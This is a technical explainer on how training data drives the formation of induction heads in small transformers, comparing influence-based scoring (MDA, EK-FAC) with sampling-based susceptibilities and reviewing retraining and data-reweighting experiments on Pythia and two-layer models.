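The retraining results are also evidence against a single trigger. High-scoring samples from early, middle and late in the window all helped the head develop, and it kept developing with a random 95% of the samples masked. In the "steady accumulation" account, the head forms once the model has trained on a critical number of tokens, and high-scoring samples make it form sooner.

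A constant supply of data can produce a sudden change because the parts of a head depend on each other. The head in the earlier example has one weight $a$ for attention and another, $c$, for copying. If it is trained only on repetitive text with the loss $-ac$, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01, both grow by 1% per step. The probe $ac$ rises from 0.0001 to only 0.01 in the first 231 steps, then reaches 1 after another 232. A graph of the probe would look flat for half the run and then rise sharply, even though the data stayed the same.

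### Is there a critical number of tokens?

Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a head to form changes with the size of each training step. If heads formed through steady accumulation, after a critical number of tokens, that number would stay the same.

They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of English web text, with different batch sizes $B$ (samples per step) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sample). They tracked the prefix-matching score and recorded the step $U$ at which it began to rise. A simple formula fitted the results:

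$$U\approx\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Multiplying $U$ by $B$ and $C$ gives the number of tokens. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size did not significantly improve the prediction.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted start of the rise | Tokens by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | Step 2,800 | 46 million |
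| 512 | 1,024 | Step 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (Pythia's settings) | Step 390 | 820 million |

The head begins to form after almost nine times as many tokens with the larger batch (second row) as with the smaller one (first row). The number of updates matters as well as the number of tokens, so a fixed token threshold can't explain this difference. Doubling the tokens in an update doesn't double its effect.

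The formula also makes the 95% masking result less puzzling. Masking leaves about 51 samples in each Pythia batch of 1,024. If training used batches that small from the start, the formula predicts that the head would need about three times as many steps, rather than twenty times, and so would form after about 15% of the usual number of tokens. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues masked samples only within a window. The head in Pythia-14M also forms much later than step 390, which suggests that the formula is less accurate for models smaller than those Aoyama and colleagues fitted.

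In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues selected training text to vary the proportion of chunks that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition made the score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. This conflicts with the claim that high-scoring samples lead to earlier formation. The conflict may be small, since a steeper rise reaches any given score sooner, which could look like earlier formation on a graph. The test also covered few settings, and its correlation of −0.64 between repetition and the starting point, though not significant, is in the direction of an earlier start.

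When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction head formed within the billion tokens. This is hard to explain by simple accumulation, in which a weaker signal would only take longer to produce a head, although a longer run might still have produced one. The result fits better with the earlier suggestion that the proportion of repetitive text matters more than the amount.

### Do the samples belong to one head?

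Chen and colleagues compared the three strongest induction heads in Pythia-14M with three other heads chosen arbitrarily. The high-scoring samples for one induction head overlapped strongly with those for the other two, and much less with those for the three arbitrarily chosen heads. If the method only found texts with a high loss, the overlap should have been similar for all six heads. A little overlap with other kinds of head is expected, because two unrelated selections of a tenth of the data would share about a tenth of their samples by chance.

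Chen and colleagues also took the 100,000 highest-scoring samples for the main induction head, in layer 3, and scored them for other heads. The scores were large for induction heads and roughly ten times smaller for most other heads. They conclude that the samples affect heads that perform induction rather than heads in general.

The tenfold gap is weaker evidence than the overlap because some heads may have small scores on every text. The probe's gradient depends on how much a head's attention and output already affect the copy targets. For a head that does something else, this gradient can be tiny, and the score is proportional to it. The overlap comparison avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the samples. To correct the gap for it, each head's average score on the selected samples could be divided by its average absolute score on random samples. If the gap remained, it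 would show that the selected samples are better aligned with induction heads.

Retraining gave similar results. When Chen and colleagues inserted or masked the samples selected for one induction head, the scores of the other induction heads changed too, so the effect isn't specific to that head. The samples may train each head directly, or they may act through a previous-token head that several induction heads share.

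The head-level score is calculated from one head's weights and a probe of that head's output, but the data that scores highest is not specific to that head. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe individual heads as "tractable handles" for studying a mechanism that several heads may share. Tracing one representative head may therefore be enough to find the data behind a function, but the lack of specificity is a limitation for anyone who wants to strengthen one head without affecting similar ones.

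The ranking also can't explain why this head became an induction head. Every head in a layer receives the same training text, so the difference probably comes from the heads' random starting weights. If so, training Pythia-14M from other starting weights should make a different head the main induction head but leave the top samples mostly the same.

A researcher could still look for data that separates similar heads. For a group of induction heads $G$, each head's score can be split into an average and a remainder:

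$$\mathcal I_h(z)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathcal I_g(z)+\delta_h(z).$$

The scores would need scaling so that no head dominates the average. Samples with a large $\delta_h$ would score higher for head $h$ than for the others. One head might respond more to short repeated names and another to long encoded strings. Inserting the samples with the largest $\delta_h$ would test whether they can change one head more than its neighbours.

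### Testing the patterns with synthetic text

If repeated structure makes these samples effective, new text with the same structure should also strengthen an induction head. Chen and colleagues built a three-step process to test this.

1. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for the induction head of Pythia-14M and converted the tokens back into text.
2. They gave the text in batches to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and asked it to ignore the subject matter and describe the fixed structure. Each description had to contain a template and rules for filling in its fields. After they removed duplicates, about 900 patterns remained.
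3. For each pattern, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to write a short Python program that generates new texts of a chosen length.

They then inserted the generated texts into the training of the four Pythia models. As reported earlier, each model's induction score rose by about 0.05. This is an increase of 9.8% to 15.8%, so patterns from the smallest model helped all four.

Patterns from a larger model worked less well. When Chen and colleagues traced the induction head of Pythia-160M and built synthetic text from its top samples, the text raised that model's induction score by only 2.6%, from 0.508 to 0.521, whereas patterns from Pythia-14M had raised it to 0.558. This supports only the claim that patterns from the small model transfer to the large one. Chen and colleagues read it as strong evidence for a broader claim, that the drivers of induction heads are the same at every model size. But if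 the drivers and the extraction process were equally good at both sizes, the two sets of patterns should have worked about equally well.

One possible reason for the gap is that heads in Pythia-160M interact more, which could make the scores for a single head noisier. DeepSeek-V3 may also have extracted worse or less varied patterns from the larger model's samples. Repeating the extraction several times for each model would show how much the results depend on that step.

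At 100,000 insertions, the synthetic text does worse than natural samples, which Chen and colleagues blame on a lack of variety. Each pattern has by then produced more than 110 texts on average. One could test this explanation by inserting 100,000 texts each time, generated from 100, 300 or 900 patterns. If lack of variety is the problem, the head should grow stronger with more patterns.

The generated texts keep the markup, punctuation and layout of their templates as well as the repetition, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, came closer with simpler synthetic data. They added snippets of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again, with no code or markup. On average, they inserted one snippet for every four natural sequences, with more at the start of training and none by the end. The snippets reliably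 increased induction-head activity in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

The control used snippets in which the second copy ran backwards. These could have taught the models to copy in reverse, but scores for reverse copying stayed near zero at every size. Repeating tokens is therefore not enough to teach every kind of copying. Forward copying may be easier for a transformer to learn, or more useful on the natural text that made up most of the training data.

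### Stronger heads without better performance

Inserting repetitive text could harm a model in other ways, so Chen and colleagues also checked broader performance in their robustness tests. Sabry and Belz examined the same risk in their larger models, using the same amount of computation with and without the snippets. The average score on 14 standard benchmarks barely changed. At the smallest size, the best synthetic mixture scored 22.5, compared with 22.7 for natural text alone. At the two larger sizes, the mixture scored higher, with 23.9 compared with 23.6 and 24.3 compared with 24.2.

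The synthetic snippets did not clearly hurt performance on these benchmarks, but the extra induction activity did not consistently improve it either. On separate tasks where the model must infer a simple rule from examples, such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

Sabry and Belz then switched off the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This harmed in-context learning more than switching off random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. They conclude that the added snippets spread induction across more heads, so models trained with them depended less on the strongest ones. A head can therefore have a higher prefix-matching score while contributing less to the model's performance.

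## Can a head's response to data be estimated by sampling weights?

The influence formula requires an inverse Hessian, which usually doesn't exist for a large network, and MDA also requires a probe for a behaviour that someone already understands. Timaeus, a research group, has developed a method that needs neither. It randomly shifts the trained weights many times, keeping the training loss low, and records which losses rise and fall together. Researchers have used it to identify the induction heads of a small model and to change how such heads form. However, its score measures something different from MDA's. For a fully trained model, it mostly measures how much the prediction of a text depends on a head's current weights, rather than whether the text would strengthen the head.

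### A cloud of weights around the trained model

Sampling starts from a probability distribution over weights called the local posterior:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Bigl(-n\beta\,R(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

Weights are more likely under the sampling distribution if their training loss $R$ is low and if they are close to the trained weights $\hat\theta$. Researchers set $n\beta$ as a single value, which controls how strongly the loss counts, while $\gamma$ controls how tightly the distribution stays around $\hat\theta$. Without this restriction, the distribution would spread over every network that fits the data instead of staying near the model being studied.

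If a model has a single weight and its training loss has curvature $h$ at the minimum, the local posterior is a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$. It is narrow when the loss curves sharply and wide when the loss is nearly flat, so the spread of the samples provides the curvature information that the influence formula takes from the inverse Hessian. Even if the loss is perfectly flat, the variance stays finite at $1/\gamma$.

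Researchers draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl(n\beta\,\nabla R_t(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\Bigr)+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\eta I).$$

Here $R_t$ is the average loss on a random batch and $\eta$ is the step size. At every step, the gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards $\hat\theta$, and the noise $\xi_t$ pushes them in a random direction. The researcher records the losses of interest during sampling, which takes only forward passes, and usually runs several independent chains from $\hat\theta$.

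### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues asks how the average of a quantity $f$ over the local posterior changes when one sample $z$ gains weight. An extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ multiplies the probability of each set of weights by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon L(z,\theta)}$, up to normalisation. Differentiating the average with the quotient rule gives

$$\left.\frac{d\,\mathbb E_\epsilon[f]}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-n\beta\Bigl(\mathbb E[f\,L(z)]-\mathbb E[f]\,\mathbb E[L(z)]\Bigr)=-n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f,L(z)\bigr).$$

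If $f$ tends to be high in the draws where the loss on $z$ is low, training more on $z$ should raise $f$. The identity is exact for the local posterior. It doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum, and it doesn't use a Hessian.

For a quadratic training loss and small shifts, it reduces to the formula from the start. The local posterior is then a Gaussian with covariance matrix $(n\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$. If $f$ and $L(z)$ are nearly linear over the width of this Gaussian, their covariance is the product of their gradients with this matrix in between:

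$$-n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f,L(z)\bigr)\approx-\nabla f^{\top}\Bigl(H+\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}I\Bigr)^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

This is the classical influence with damping $\lambda=\gamma/(n\beta)$. In the earlier example with samples 1, 2, 3 and 6, the trained parameter was 3 and the classical influence of sample 6 on it was $+3$. With $\gamma=0$, a draw $3+\Delta$ of the parameter has variance $1/(n\beta)$, and its loss on sample 6 is $4.5-3\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2$. The covariance of this loss with the parameter is $-3/(n\beta)$, because $\Delta$ and $\Delta^2$ are uncorrelated in a symmetric bell curve. Multiplying by $-n\beta$ gives $+3$, which matches the classical influence.

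When $f$ and the sample's loss both curve noticeably, the covariance contains a term that the classical formula lacks. Kreer and colleagues derive it as half the trace of $H_fH^{-1}H_zH^{-1}$, where $H_f$ and $H_z$ are the Hessians of $f$ and of the sample's loss. They treat it as a correction that shrinks as the dataset grows, but it becomes the main term for a head's susceptibility.

In retraining tests on small image classifiers, Kreer and colleagues' scores predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC did. The scores did worse on a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which the group attributes to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

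The function $f$ can be the probe of an attention head. A researcher could let only the head's weights vary, record the probe and the loss on each training sample, and use the negative covariance between the two as that sample's score. This would be a sampling version of MDA without Kronecker factors, and comparing its ranking with MDA's would test EK-FAC. Timaeus's work on heads instead replaced the probe with a quantity that every head has.

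### The susceptibility of a head

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure a head by how much the model's overall loss rises when only that head's weights vary:

$$\phi_h(\theta_h)=R(\theta_h,\hat\theta_r)-R(\hat\theta_h,\hat\theta_r).$$

As before, $\theta_h$ are the head's weights and $\theta_r$ the rest, which stay at their trained values.

The perturbation shifts the data distribution slightly towards one token $y$ in one context $x$. Since the proportions must still add up to one, every other token loses a little weight. The head's susceptibility to that token is the resulting change in the average of $\phi_h$, divided by $n\beta$:

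$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_h,\;\ell_{xy}-R\bigr),$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on predicting $y$ after $x$.

If changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make $y$ less probable, the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues say that such a head "expresses" the continuation, because its present weights help to predict $y$. If those changes make $y$ more probable, the susceptibility is positive, and the head "suppresses" the continuation. It may be promoting a different token or simply lowering the probability of $y$.

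The subtraction of $R$ complicates this reading. The table gives invented changes in loss for three draws of a head's weights.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loss | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | |
| Loss on token A | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.027 |
| Loss on token B | 0 | +0.05 | +0.1 | +0.003 |
| Loss on token C | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.040 |

The head expresses A and suppresses C. Like C, token B has a positive susceptibility, but damaging the head makes B harder to predict, only less so than the average token. A positive value can therefore mean either suppression or below-average dependence on the head. Baker and colleagues later subtract each head's mean over all tokens, so the values are still relative to an average token. Identifying actual suppression would require looking at the covariance with $\ell_{xy}$ alone.

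A token's susceptibility depends on its context. For one head in the earlier layer of Baker and colleagues' model, the token "to" has mostly positive susceptibilities as an ordinary word and negative ones inside LaTeX commands. Susceptibilities also measure something different from the effect of removing the head, since they had almost no correlation with the resulting change in loss in the comparisons Baker and colleagues made.

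### Curvature instead of gradient

MDA and the susceptibility can disagree completely about which texts matter to a head. To see why, suppose the head is at a minimum of the training loss and everything else stays frozen. Write $\Delta$ for the shift in the head's weights. The gradient of the overall loss is zero at a minimum, so the measured quantity has no linear term:

$$\phi_h\approx\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_{hh}\Delta.$$

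The loss on a sample $z$, which can be a single token, has both a linear and a quadratic term:

$$L(z)\approx L(z,\hat\theta)+g_z^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_z\Delta.$$

Here $g_z$ and $H_z$ are the gradient and the Hessian of the sample's loss with respect to the head's weights. Under a Gaussian centred on zero, $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ are equally likely. Reversing $\Delta$ leaves $\phi_h$ unchanged and flips the sign of $g_z^{\top}\Delta$, so their covariance is zero and the gradient drops out. The two quadratic terms remain. With $\Sigma=(n\beta H_{hh}+\gamma I)^{-1}$ for the covariance matrix of $\Delta$, the susceptibility is

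$$\chi_z\approx-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(H_{hh}\,\Sigma\,(H_z-H_{hh})\,\Sigma\bigr).$$

If $\gamma$ is negligible, this simplifies to

$$\chi_z\approx-\frac{1}{2(n\beta)^2}\Bigl(\mathrm{tr}\bigl(H_{hh}^{-1}H_z\bigr)-d_h\Bigr),$$

where $d_h$ is the number of weights in the head. A sample whose loss curves like the average loss has a trace of $d_h$ and a susceptibility of zero. A sample whose loss curves more steeply has a negative susceptibility, because small changes to the head hurt its prediction more than they hurt an average one.

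A head with one weight $v$ illustrates the contrast. In this example, the training loss has curvature 2, and the probe increases by 1 when $v$ increases by 1. The susceptibilities use $n\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$.

| | Gradient of its loss | Curvature of its loss | Probe-based score | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | −1 | 2 | +½ | 0 |
| Text B | 0 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| Text C | +1 | 2 | −½ | 0 |

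Training on A strengthens the head and training on C weakens it, but both have the same susceptibility as an average text. B's susceptibility is different because its prediction depends heavily on the weight keeping its current value. B does not stand out on the probe-based score because another training step on B would not change the head.

A probe-based score is the natural choice for finding which texts would strengthen or weaken a known behaviour, but it can miss texts that the model has already learned from. A susceptibility can still detect those texts, though it doesn't show which way they would push the head's weights.

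EK-FAC would be a poor substitute for sampling here, even though it seems suited to estimating a trace of Hessians. It approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a single prediction depends on the context and the model's probabilities but not on which token actually came next. Two different next tokens after the same text would therefore get the same score. In the quadratic approximation, only the part of the Hessian that EK-FAC leaves out distinguishes them.

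The sampler's settings also affect which directions count. In the general formula, a direction with curvature $h$ has the weight

$$\frac{h}{(n\beta h+\gamma)^2},$$

which is largest at $h=\gamma/(n\beta)$. Baker and colleagues use $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, so the peak is at a curvature of 10. Directions with a curvature of 0.1 or 1,000 count about a twenty-fifth as much. Changing $\gamma$ therefore changes the quantity being measured as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

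The derivation applies to a head that has finished forming. In the middle of training, the average loss still has a nonzero gradient with respect to the head's weights, so $\phi_h$ has a linear term and the sample's gradient matters again. But the formula then compares that gradient with the average training gradient rather than with the gradient of a chosen behaviour. For larger shifts of the weights, third derivatives also make the sample's gradient matter.

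### The induction circuit in a two-layer model

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no multilayer perceptrons. Earlier work had identified what many of its heads do. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which use the output of two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. These five heads form the induction circuit.

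They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including code, patents, emails and scientific papers, and estimated the susceptibility of every head to every token. This gives a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head. Principal component analysis then finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the matrix. Each pattern has a list of tokens and a list of heads that respond to them together. The first three components in each layer account for these shares of the variance:

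| Component | Earlier layer | Later layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Boundaries between words |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly, matching closing brackets |

The second component separates the five heads of the induction circuit from the remaining eleven. Among tokens, it separates repeated pairs from word endings. The calculation used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit, and it gave the same division in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random seeds. The shares of 1.83% and 0.39% are about 39% and 45% of the variance left after removing the first component.

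The first component is almost the same for every head. Susceptibilities are high for word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets, and low for spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that this component reflects the model having learned to divide text into words.

Another possible reason is how they estimate the covariance. A covariance subtracts the product of two averages. They take the average of $\phi_h$ from draws in which only the head varies, but the average of $\ell_{xy}-R$ from draws in which the whole network varies. Writing $\mathbb E_h$ for averages over head-only draws and $\mathbb E_{\text{all}}$ for averages over whole-network draws, the estimate is

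$$\hat\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}_h(\phi_h,\ell_{xy}-R)+\mathbb E_h[\phi_h]\Bigl(\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[\ell_{xy}-R]-\mathbb E_h[\ell_{xy}-R]\Bigr).$$

The covariance is the quantity in the derivation above. The added term depends largely on how much noise in the whole network hurts the prediction of $y$, which is the same for all heads. This term could be large, because the whole network has far more weights to vary than one head, and it would give every column of the matrix a similar pattern. It would also be positive for the predictions most sensitive to noise, whatever the head contributes.

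*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. In the same model, the average susceptibility to repeated pairs is positive for every head, including the induction heads. Taken literally, the positive sign would mean that even the induction heads suppress induction. The heads differ only in the size of their response, and the contrast between expression and suppression appears after the response they share is removed.

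Computing the covariance from head-only draws would show how much of the first component comes from the estimator. This would need no new sampling, because the estimate already uses the token losses from those draws. The estimator affects the second component less, because that component describes how heads differ.

### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, using 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. For each of the 780,000 tokens, they estimated one susceptibility per head, then subtracted the token's average over the heads. This removes the shared response that dominates the smaller model's matrix.

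They then linked each token to the tokens with the most similar lists and searched for clusters with many links between their own tokens and few to other tokens, which produced 510 clusters. The clusters depend on a token's role as well as its identity. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket after a function name is in a different cluster from one that introduces an option in a list. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. In a check of 30 random clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

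To compare the clusters with another method, Gordon and colleagues looked for matches among the features of sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-70M. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of randomly chosen clusters. They found matches for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. They warn against overinterpreting this number because several features can be active on a token, whereas each token belongs to at most one cluster. In addition, some clusters contain only one token, such as the opening bracket, and a feature that responds to this token everywhere might match without capturing the token's role.

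The clusters found in the smallest model also appear in larger ones. When Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens in the same cluster still had similar responses, while tokens in random groups did not. When they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. This could be because sampling is harder in larger models or because their responses mix more patterns.

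The clusters describe a finished model's responses across all its heads. They don't show which training data produced any one head. Finding that out requires changing the data and retraining.

### Changing the weight of repeated tokens

Wang and Murfet ran such a test with the two-layer architecture. Their reasoning treats the response matrix as a set of predictions. If $dh$ is a small change in the weights of the training tokens and $d\mu$ is the resulting change in the heads' average values of $\phi_h$, then, with heads as rows and tokens as columns,

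$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu,$$

up to a constant factor. The matrix $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a pseudoinverse, which returns the smallest change in the data that best produces a desired change in the model. When the target is the head pattern of one principal component, the answer is simply to reweight the tokens along the same component. To change the induction circuit, they therefore changed the weight of tokens with strongly negative values on the second component, most of which continue a repeated sequence.

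They computed this value for each training token from the susceptibilities of the original, fully trained model. Tokens below −2 received a chosen weight in the loss, tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly in between. With a chosen weight of 4, a token at −1 has a weight of 2.5. For each of four weightings, they trained four models from different seeds. The last column gives the second component's share of the variance for one seed.

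| Weight of tokens below −2 | Effect on induction heads | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (unchanged) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores; often three | 2.16% |

The prefix-matching score and the score for previous-token heads changed in the same direction. The variance share fell sharply when induction heads failed to form, but it didn't rise when there were more of them, so it is a poor measure of how strong the circuit is.

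The interventions had side effects. On the original data, the unchanged weighting gave the lowest loss, and zero weight gave the highest. Zero weight also changed the heads' susceptibilities to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. More or stronger induction heads did not make the model better overall, as Sabry and Belz also found with their synthetic snippets.

### Why zero weight does more than deletion

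Giving zero weight to the data selected using susceptibilities almost prevented induction heads from forming, whereas deleting MDA's top samples usually only delayed their formation. The two interventions removed very different amounts of training signal, so the difference doesn't show that susceptibilities select better data.

The deletions left about half of the positive influence in the window and all the repetitive text after it. Wang and Murfet kept the weight at zero throughout the run of around 20,000 steps, well past when induction heads normally form. A head that was merely late would have had time to appear in that run, but the model had little data left from which to learn copying.

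Zero weight also applies to single tokens. A text with a low MDA score may still contain a few repeated names, and a head can learn from them even after the most repetitive texts are deleted. Zero weight removes the loss on strongly repetitive tokens wherever they occur. The model still reads these tokens as context, but predicting them no longer trains any head to copy.

The models also differ. Wang and Murfet's model has only two layers and no multilayer perceptrons. To limit computation, they also measured only enough data for about 4,000 training steps and trained on it several times, with the same tokens masked each time.

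A fair comparison would use one model and remove the same number of tokens for the same length of time, choosing them once by MDA score and once by susceptibility. It should also test a simple rule that gives zero weight to the tokens in induction patterns, which Baker and colleagues define as repeated pairs of tokens whose second token follows the first less than 5% of the time in ordinary text. If this rule prevented induction heads just as well, the compute-intensive sampling would be unnecessary for this circuit. The four weightings include neither this rule nor a control with randomly chosen tokens.

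The experiment also only partly tests the equation behind it, which predicts how a small change in the data shifts a trained model's local posterior. Wang and Murfet instead made large changes to the data, trained new models from random weights, and measured attention patterns. Their result is good evidence that the second component identifies tokens that matter for forming induction heads, but weaker evidence that the equation's linear prediction is accurate.

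### Tests on brackets and physical data

In a second experiment in *Patterning*, an intervention worked for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that also allowed a shortcut: checking only whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They used whole-model susceptibilities to design two changes to the training data, one to favour each solution, and trained 100 models on each version.

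On sequences that distinguish the two solutions, accuracy (where 1 means correct nesting) averaged 0.310 with the original data. The change meant to favour counting lowered it to 0.004, and the one meant to favour nesting raised it to 0.497. However, the second change made nesting a simpler solution, when it was supposed to make counting a more complex one, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for the linear approximation.

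Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used susceptibilities to predict which data would help a model learn, then tested the prediction. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The training data mixed sparse and dense grids. To focus on the path, they used the losses at sites that had to be occupied for it to continue. From the susceptibilities, they predicted that sparse grids would make the path rule easier to learn. New models learned the rule faster when sparse grids were more common in their training data, and more slowly when dense grids were more common.

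Susceptibilities from the losses at all sites instead mainly showed how well the model had adjusted to each density, because most sites have nothing to do with the path. A researcher therefore has to choose which predictions to measure, even when not using a probe for a head. In these experiments $\phi$ is always the loss on a dataset and all the weights vary, so the results support the general method but don't test whether it can identify data for a single attention head.

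### Sampler settings and cost

No established rule exists for choosing the sampler's settings. The experiments with retraining or known circuits used these values:

| Experiment | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Step size | Chains | Draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model, single tokens (Baker and colleagues) | 30 | 300 | 0.001 | 4 | 100 |
| Two-layer model, reweighting (Wang and Murfet) | 30 | 300 | 0.0003 | 4 | 300 |
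| Bracket models (Wang and Murfet) | 100 | 500 | 0.000003 | 4 | 5,000 |

Successive draws resemble each other, so 100 draws carry less information than 100 independent ones. With the settings in the top row, each step in a flat direction removes 15% of the current displacement, so halving the displacement takes about four steps. The bracket models' chains tended to become unstable with larger steps. Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling their main limitation and say the effect of the settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood.

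Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Each draw requires a forward pass over every token being scored, and each head needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours to score single tokens in four versions of the 3-million-parameter model. For the reweighting experiment, Wang and Murfet report about 7.7 billion forward passes, around 500 times the compute used to train the model. They suggest training a separate model to predict susceptibilities, which would avoid sampling for every token.

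MDA needs far less compute than sampling to score a large corpus against one known behaviour. With four chains of 100 draws, a sampling version of the score would need 400 forward passes per training sequence, while MDA needs the equivalent of about 1.5 for the induction head of Pythia-160M. At the same speed per pass, scoring for that head would take roughly 12,600 GPU-hours with sampling, compared with 47 with MDA.

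Sampling compares better with EK-FAC when there is less text to score. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 sequences on 18 test texts in Pythia models of different sizes. For the largest models, sampling was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC because it doesn't need to estimate curvature first. On small image models with many more samples, EK-FAC was about five times as fast as sampling.

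Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Other researchers have used the same kind of sampling to measure the complexity of whole models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but the retraining test on induction heads has so far used only the 3-million-parameter model.
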